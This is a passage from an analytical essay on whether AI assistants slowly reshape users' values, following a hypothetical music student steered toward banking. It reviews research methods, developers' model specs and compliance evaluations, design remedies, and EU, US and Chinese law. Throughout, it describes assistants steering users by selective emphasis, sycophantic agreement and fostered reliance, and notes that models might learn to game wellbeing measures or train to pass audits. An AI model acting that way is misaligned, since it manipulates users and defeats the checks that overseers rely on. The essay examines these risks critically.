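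A small average change can also hide large changes in a small share of users. Suppose an assistant shifts 2% of its users by a full standard deviation and does not affect anyone else. If it has 300 million users, that is six million people, but the average shift is 0.02 standard deviations. A simple comparison of averages would need about 39,000 people per group to detect it. Few universities could run a trial that large, but a company that already tests features on its users might be able to.

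Effects in opposite directions are even harder to detect. If an assistant makes half its users more ambitious and the other half less ambitious, the average may not change. Researchers would need to check whether people's values had become more spread out, and follow individuals as well as groups. Li and colleagues cite research in which social media use was associated with better momentary well-being for some adolescents, worse for others, and little difference for the rest.

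A researcher who searches for affected subgroups by testing 20 of them should expect about one to show a "significant" result by chance at the usual 5% threshold, even if there is no real effect in any of them. Researchers can reduce the risk of false positives by naming the likely subgroups before the trial and testing any surprising finding again with new people.

### Cheaper substitutes

Large trials are slow and expensive, so researchers sometimes have one language model play the user while another plays the assistant. *SimulatorArena* (2025) argues that simulated users can be an effective, low-cost substitute for people in testing assistants. However, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people and reports that the simulated users were too cooperative, too alike in style and too positive in their feedback, and lacked realistic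 frustration. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) adds that judging simulated conversations one at a time can miss patterns that distinguish them from real ones, much as the student's log seemed harmless when each reply was read alone.

These comparisons mostly concern completing tasks, and simulating a person's values over two years is probably harder. Researchers could overestimate an assistant's influence if a simulated student cooperates too readily. Mitchell and colleagues warn that simulations drift into unrealistic scenarios over long periods and can't reveal risks missing from the model's training data. If a simulated cellist gives up music after 900 replies, that is a language model's prediction of what such a person would write, not evidence that a real cellist would do the same.

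Simulated or scripted users are more useful for testing how an assistant behaves. Researchers could send it the student's 200 career questions twice, once with an early mention of his debts and once without, and count how often the replies discussed income first. They could also vary the memory settings, the order of the messages and the gaps between sessions. Mitchell and colleagues stress those gaps because ten mentions of depressive thoughts in one evening may reflect curiosity, while ten mentions over ten weeks may be a warning sign. A multi-turn test could show in an afternoon that the assistant's replies are slanted towards income, but it could not show how that slant affects users.

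Chat histories that users agree to share come from real people and can go back years. They may contain what the student wrote about music at nineteen, a baseline that nobody set out to collect at the time. They also link one person's conversations to each other, which Sharma and colleagues' transcript study could not do. But the people who share their histories may be unusual, and a log alone can show that a person's language changed alongside the assistant's advice but not that the advice caused the change.

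Mitchell and colleagues call for better measures of how people change as they use chatbots, long-term collections of conversations, and training methods that reduce long-term harm. Models could estimate psychological traits from what users write, but the researchers caution that such estimates can be weak and culturally narrow, and that people who don't mention a feeling may still have it. They would eventually use such measures as feedback in training. This seems risky while the measures are poor, because a model could learn to change what users write about their lives without improving those lives. They also recommend letting people change their data-sharing permissions over time, which seems fair because someone's later messages may be far more private than their first.

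### What would count against the worry?

A null result would be most convincing if the assistant actually had a slant. Suppose 1,570 young adults in each of two groups complete a two-year trial of an assistant, having agreed that its emphasis may vary. Its answers are truthful in both groups, but when comparing careers it usually mentions income first in one group and varies the order in the other. Researchers confirm this difference from the logs, and people in both groups keep asking for advice.

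If the groups' average values were the same at the end, the 95% confidence interval would extend only about 0.07 standard deviations either way, so an average effect of 0.1 standard deviations would be unlikely. If values were also equally spread out in both groups, similar numbers had abandoned earlier ambitions, friends saw no difference, and both groups rated the invented cellist's life alike, it would be hard to argue that small suggestions of this kind commonly add up to a different life, at least for young adults over two years.

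## What could developers and lawmakers do?

Until someone runs a trial of that kind, developers and lawmakers have to decide what to do without knowing how often slow influence changes people. Most of their measures so far deal with single conversations, and only a few would have made any difference to the music student.

### The first list of remedies

Gabriel and colleagues proposed a remedy for each way they thought an assistant might gain undue influence. To stop people trusting an assistant too much, they suggested limiting its memory, its personalisation and how often people use it, and having it avoid phrases such as "I feel". Of all their remedies, these limits address slow change most directly, because familiarity builds up over months. An assistant with no memory could not have stored the student's worry about debt and returned to it every week.

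It would also have been less useful, as Gabriel and colleagues concede, and it could not have detected that he had stopped mentioning concerts. The evidence on such limits is mixed. In the five-day trial, memory had no measurable effect on people's confidence that they could cope, but in the other experiment, user profiles made models more likely to agree when they shouldn't. Neither experiment tested whether removing memory protects people's values over a year.

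Less authoritative language, reminders of the assistant's limits and easy ways to check its sources are better suited to protecting people from false claims than from persuasion that uses true ones, such as the salary figures.

Gabriel and colleagues also suggested that an assistant should tell users when and how it is trying to influence them. This could expose a slant that a bank had paid for, but not one that arose by accident in training, because the developer wouldn't know about it. General warnings have also done poorly in tests. Warnings about sycophancy and biased writing assistants failed, and Isabel Gallegos and colleagues reported in 2025 that labelling policy messages as AI-written did not make them less persuasive, although most people believed the labels. A more specific notice might work better. If the student had been told that 19 of his last 20 comparisons began with pay,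 he could have acted on it.

Reminders to take a break during long sessions don't address long relationships. Somebody who asks a chatbot three questions a day for two years would never see one. Reminders that a chatbot isn't human may even do some harm. The public health researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo have argued that these reminders could distress isolated people, some of whom confide in a chatbot precisely because it isn't a person.

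El-Sayed and colleagues recommend using language models to classify outputs as manipulative or not, partly because people can review only a small share of conversations. To detect the slant in the student's conversations, a classifier would have to compare them with one another, which would mean analysing two years of private messages.

### What developers promise

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own. It lists "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" as one form of steering, which describes the student's log well. But a habit that a model picked up from its training data is hard to call an agenda, so the rule may not cover it.

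The same version tells models to assume that users have a weak preference for self-actualisation unless there is evidence otherwise. Models must also not form relationships that reduce people's desire or capacity for human company. In one example, a user asks whether to break up with a man she is no longer sure she likes. The approved reply leaves the decision to her and asks when her feelings began to change, while the rejected one tells her to move on. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also describes a commitment to optimise responses for users' benefit rather than for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", though its effect depends largely on who decides which time is beneficial.

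On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values. One is human agency, which CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* summarises as helping users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives an example very close to the student's case. A model that helps someone compare job offers may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it shows those assumptions and lets the person correct them. Under this rule, the student's assistant could have put pay first because of his debts, but it would have had to tell him so.

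OpenAI wants to stop models from quietly tailoring their answers to what they know about someone. In an example from Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, committed Democrats who ask about a Supreme Court decision should get both sides' arguments unless they explicitly ask for a partisan view.

These rules target slants based on personal information, so they wouldn't cover a model that put pay first for everyone. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The complaint seems fair here. An assistant can easily respect a priority the user brought to the conversation, but it is much harder to know what to do with one that grew out of the assistant's own replies.

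Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude relies more on judgment than on rules. The company wants Claude to consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and to avoid encouraging reliance that they would not endorse on reflection. It also wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is. Asking what users would endorse on reflection has the same weakness as other tests of endorsement, since the student at twenty-one would happily endorse his reliance.

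Google DeepMind has mainly treated manipulation as a dangerous capability to test for. In September 2025 it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets thresholds for severe risks. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically in high-stakes settings, causing harm on a severe scale. A mild, unplanned slant in careers advice would probably fall below it.

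### Do the models comply?

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short prompts covering 225 parts of the Model Spec. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded each response from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant.

| Model | Compliant responses |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
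| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they didn't weight the prompts by importance or by how often such situations arise. The company also used one of its own models to grade its models. For slow change, the main limitation is that each prompt is a short conversation, so a model could pass every test and still produce the student's log. Guo and Wolfe list longer conversations as future work.

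OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* says the company has added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. Emotional reliance here means unhealthy attachment that could replace support from other people or disrupt daily life. Search Engine Journal reports OpenAI's claim that its October 2025 update cut responses that fell short of the desired behaviour by 65% to 80%. The figures come from the company's own evaluations and from clinicians' reviews. They cover only what the model wrote, so they can't show whether users became less reliant on it.

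GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* concludes that there is evidence of compliance with model specs, but that it has significant gaps. *Who's in Charge?* provides some of the best evidence about Anthropic. In the conversations it examines, Claude's harsh verdicts on users' partners are hard to reconcile with concern for long-term flourishing. Those conversations took place a few weeks before Anthropic published its current constitution, so they test the company's earlier training.

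### Designs that leave the thinking to the user

An assistant could ask people what they think before it answers. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this kind of design with 199 people who used an AI to help make meals lower in carbohydrates. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait or ask for it. These designs reduced people's reliance on wrong suggestions more than explaining the suggestions did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so a developer who trained an assistant on users' approval would tend to remove them.

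For the student, the question might have been what he would enjoy about each summer. Answering it would have given him practice at working out what he wanted and left a dated record of his reasons. A sycophantic model might agree with whatever he wrote, but the developer could avoid this by hiding his answer from the model until it had replied.

Developers could also have models offer several perspectives without waiting for users to ask for them. Nikhil Sharma and colleagues found in 2024 that people asked more one-sided questions when they searched for information with a chatbot than with ordinary web search. Developers could have the model vary which consideration it raises first, except when one is more urgent. For example, someone choosing a job while facing eviction needs to hear about pay before job satisfaction.

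ChatGPT already lets people view and delete its saved memories. An entry such as "interested in finance careers" would be more useful if it also showed when the assistant stored it and which message it came from. The student might then see that his supposed interest began with one remark after a bad rehearsal. Deleting the entry would change later replies but would not undo any change in him.

Developers could also penalise an AI system during training for shifting users' preferences, as Carroll and colleagues did in simulation, but they would have to decide which version of the user to protect.

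### Who decides what counts as growth?

Suppose the assistant detects after eighteen months that the student no longer mentions the cello. If it does nothing, he may never think about a change that would once have dismayed him. If it starts praising music to win him back, it is steering him again, this time in a direction his old teacher would prefer. To protect his development, the assistant needs some idea of what good development is, and he may not share that idea.

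OpenAI gives this sort of worry as a reason for having models follow a hierarchy of instructions instead of the company's view of what is good for society, which would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". According to Clubic, in the October 2026 version the company considers it paternalistic for a model to secretly decide what someone really wants. The model should help people think, for instance before they send an angry email, but not treat its prediction of what they want as their decision.

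Clubic's account includes an example of how this might work. A user has asked ChatGPT to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks for a chocolate fondant. The model should ask him once whether he wants to make an exception, and place the order if he does. If he wants cupcakes for his child's class, it shouldn't ask.

This seems a sensible compromise, and Gabriel and colleagues also thought that assistants may help people keep commitments to their own long-term goals. It works well for desserts because the user chose the rule himself and little is at stake if he breaks it. A career is more difficult. At nineteen, the student might have asked to be reminded of music whenever he was about to give it up. By twenty-one he might find the reminders irritating and switch them off, and the assistant couldn't tell whether he had matured or drifted. It could reasonably ask him about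 it once, but refusing to stop would put what he wanted at nineteen above what he wants now.

Developers can avoid some of these judgments by protecting how people choose and leaving the choice to them. They can make assumptions visible, vary the order of considerations and refuse payment to slant advice without deciding whether someone should play the cello or work at a bank. These measures aren't perfectly neutral, though. A woman who wants to follow her parents' wishes may not welcome an assistant that keeps asking what *she* wants, and an assistant that asked everyone this would be spreading a particular ideal of how to live.

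For adults, these limited protections still seem better than an assistant with its own plan for their growth. Stronger protection is easier to justify for children, since parents and schools already make many decisions for them. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August update that clarified the company's principles on appropriate relational interactions with teenagers.

### The European ban on manipulation

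Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans some AI practices. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 5(1)(a) bans manipulation only when several elements are present together.

| What Article 5(1)(a) requires | If a bank secretly paid for the slant | If nobody planned the slant |
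|---|---|---|
| A subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Arguable | Doubtful |
| Behaviour materially distorted because the technique appreciably impaired an informed decision | Arguable, since he didn't know about the payment | Doubtful, since he knew the facts about both careers |
| A decision he would not otherwise have taken | Possible but hard to prove | Possible but hard to prove |
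| Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | Doubtful | Doubtful |

The word "purposefully" in the EU AI Act does not exempt every unplanned slant. The Act covers manipulative techniques that have either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, and the European Commission's guidelines, first published in February 2025, allow that a system may learn such techniques from its training data or from human feedback without anyone intending it. Even so, it would be hard to describe putting the salary first as a manipulative technique.

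The EU AI Act may cover this harm even though it develops slowly. A recital, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, mentions harms "that may be accumulated over time" when it discusses the exploitation of vulnerable people. The guidelines on the Act include cumulative effects, duration and reversibility among the factors for judging whether a harm is significant. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

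The bigger problem is the kind of harm, because the recital refers in particular to physical health, psychological health and financial interests. The student, now a banker, is healthy and content, and earns more than most cellists. "In particular" leaves room for other harms, but a court would have to accept that the student had suffered a significant one. The case would be much stronger if a companion app had encouraged someone to drop her friends and she had become depressed.

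Article 5(1)(b) bans the exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but not a manipulative technique or an impaired decision. The student was an adult, and ordinary student debt probably doesn't count as such a situation, though over-indebtedness may under the guidelines. The guidelines exclude loneliness because anyone may experience it. An app that preyed on lonely people would therefore be banned only if it fell under Article 5(1)(a).

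Older consumer law may be more useful if a bank paid for the slant in an AI's career advice. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a trader who hides the commercial intent of a practice can commit a misleading omission if this is likely to affect a consumer's decision about a transaction. But choosing a career isn't a purchase, so a lawyer would have to find a transaction to base the claim on.

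### Laws on companion chatbots

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. Operators must have a protocol for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They must also tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues.

California's Senate Bill 243 has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires chatbot operators to have a suicide-prevention protocol and to disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled. Every three hours, operators must by default remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People who suffer an injury because an operator broke the law can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more.

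These duties address the dangers that prompted them, such as a chatbot playing along with a teenager in crisis. They would hardly affect the music student, who knew he was talking to software and rarely did so for long. Both laws also exclude some systems used only for business purposes, and it's not always obvious when a general assistant becomes a companion. New York's definition depends partly on whether the system remembers users, asks unprompted questions about their emotions and keeps up a personal dialogue, and an assistant that writes spreadsheet formulas could also do all three.

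China's rules on human-like AI services came into force on 15 July 2026. The draft published by the country's internet regulator in December 2025 came closer to addressing slow influence than either American law. It barred providers from designing services with the goal of replacing social interaction, controlling users' psychology or inducing dependence. It also prohibited using algorithmic manipulation or "emotional traps" to lead people into unreasonable decisions, and required a reminder after two hours of continuous use.

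The same draft called for training data that reflected core socialist values. This raises the paternalism problem again, with a government in place of a company, because a state that protects people from chatbots' influence may have its own views on what they should think.

### Freedom of thought

Some lawyers think human rights law already covers this kind of harm. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects freedom of thought. States may sometimes restrict how people act on their beliefs, but never the thoughts themselves. In a 2021 report to the United Nations General Assembly, Ahmed Shaheed, then the special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, proposed that the right includes freedom from impermissible alteration of one's thoughts. The barrister Susie Alegre makes a related case against manipulative technology in *Freedom to Think* (2022).

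This argument fits slow change better than the AI Act does, because a person wouldn't have to prove illness or financial loss to claim that an assistant had interfered with their thinking. But courts would have to decide which interference is "impermissible". Because the right is absolute, they can't weigh an interference against its benefits, as they can with limits on speech. If every influence that changed a person's thinking counted, teaching would violate the right. Courts would therefore first have to distinguish manipulation from persuasion, and philosophers have not agreed on how to do that.

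Greece convicted three air force officers of trying to convert people to their Pentecostal faith. In *Larissis v. Greece* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights accepted the convictions for approaching airmen of lower rank, who might have found it hard to walk away, but not those for approaching civilians. A court might similarly judge an AI assistant more strictly if its user had come to depend on it, although the analogy is imperfect because nobody has to obey an assistant.

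Human rights treaties bind states, not companies, so governments would usually have to pass laws before a user could rely on the right against a developer. Such laws could conflict with the freedom to give and receive information. In the United States, developers would probably use the First Amendment to challenge limits on a chatbot's truthful answers.

Lawmakers could instead require large providers to test their assistants for slants and publish the results. An auditor could use scripted career questions, and neither the auditor nor the regulator would have to decide which career anyone should choose. Such tests would miss any slant that nobody had thought to look for, and developers might train their models to pass them. Providers would also have to repeat the tests whenever they changed the model or its memory settings.
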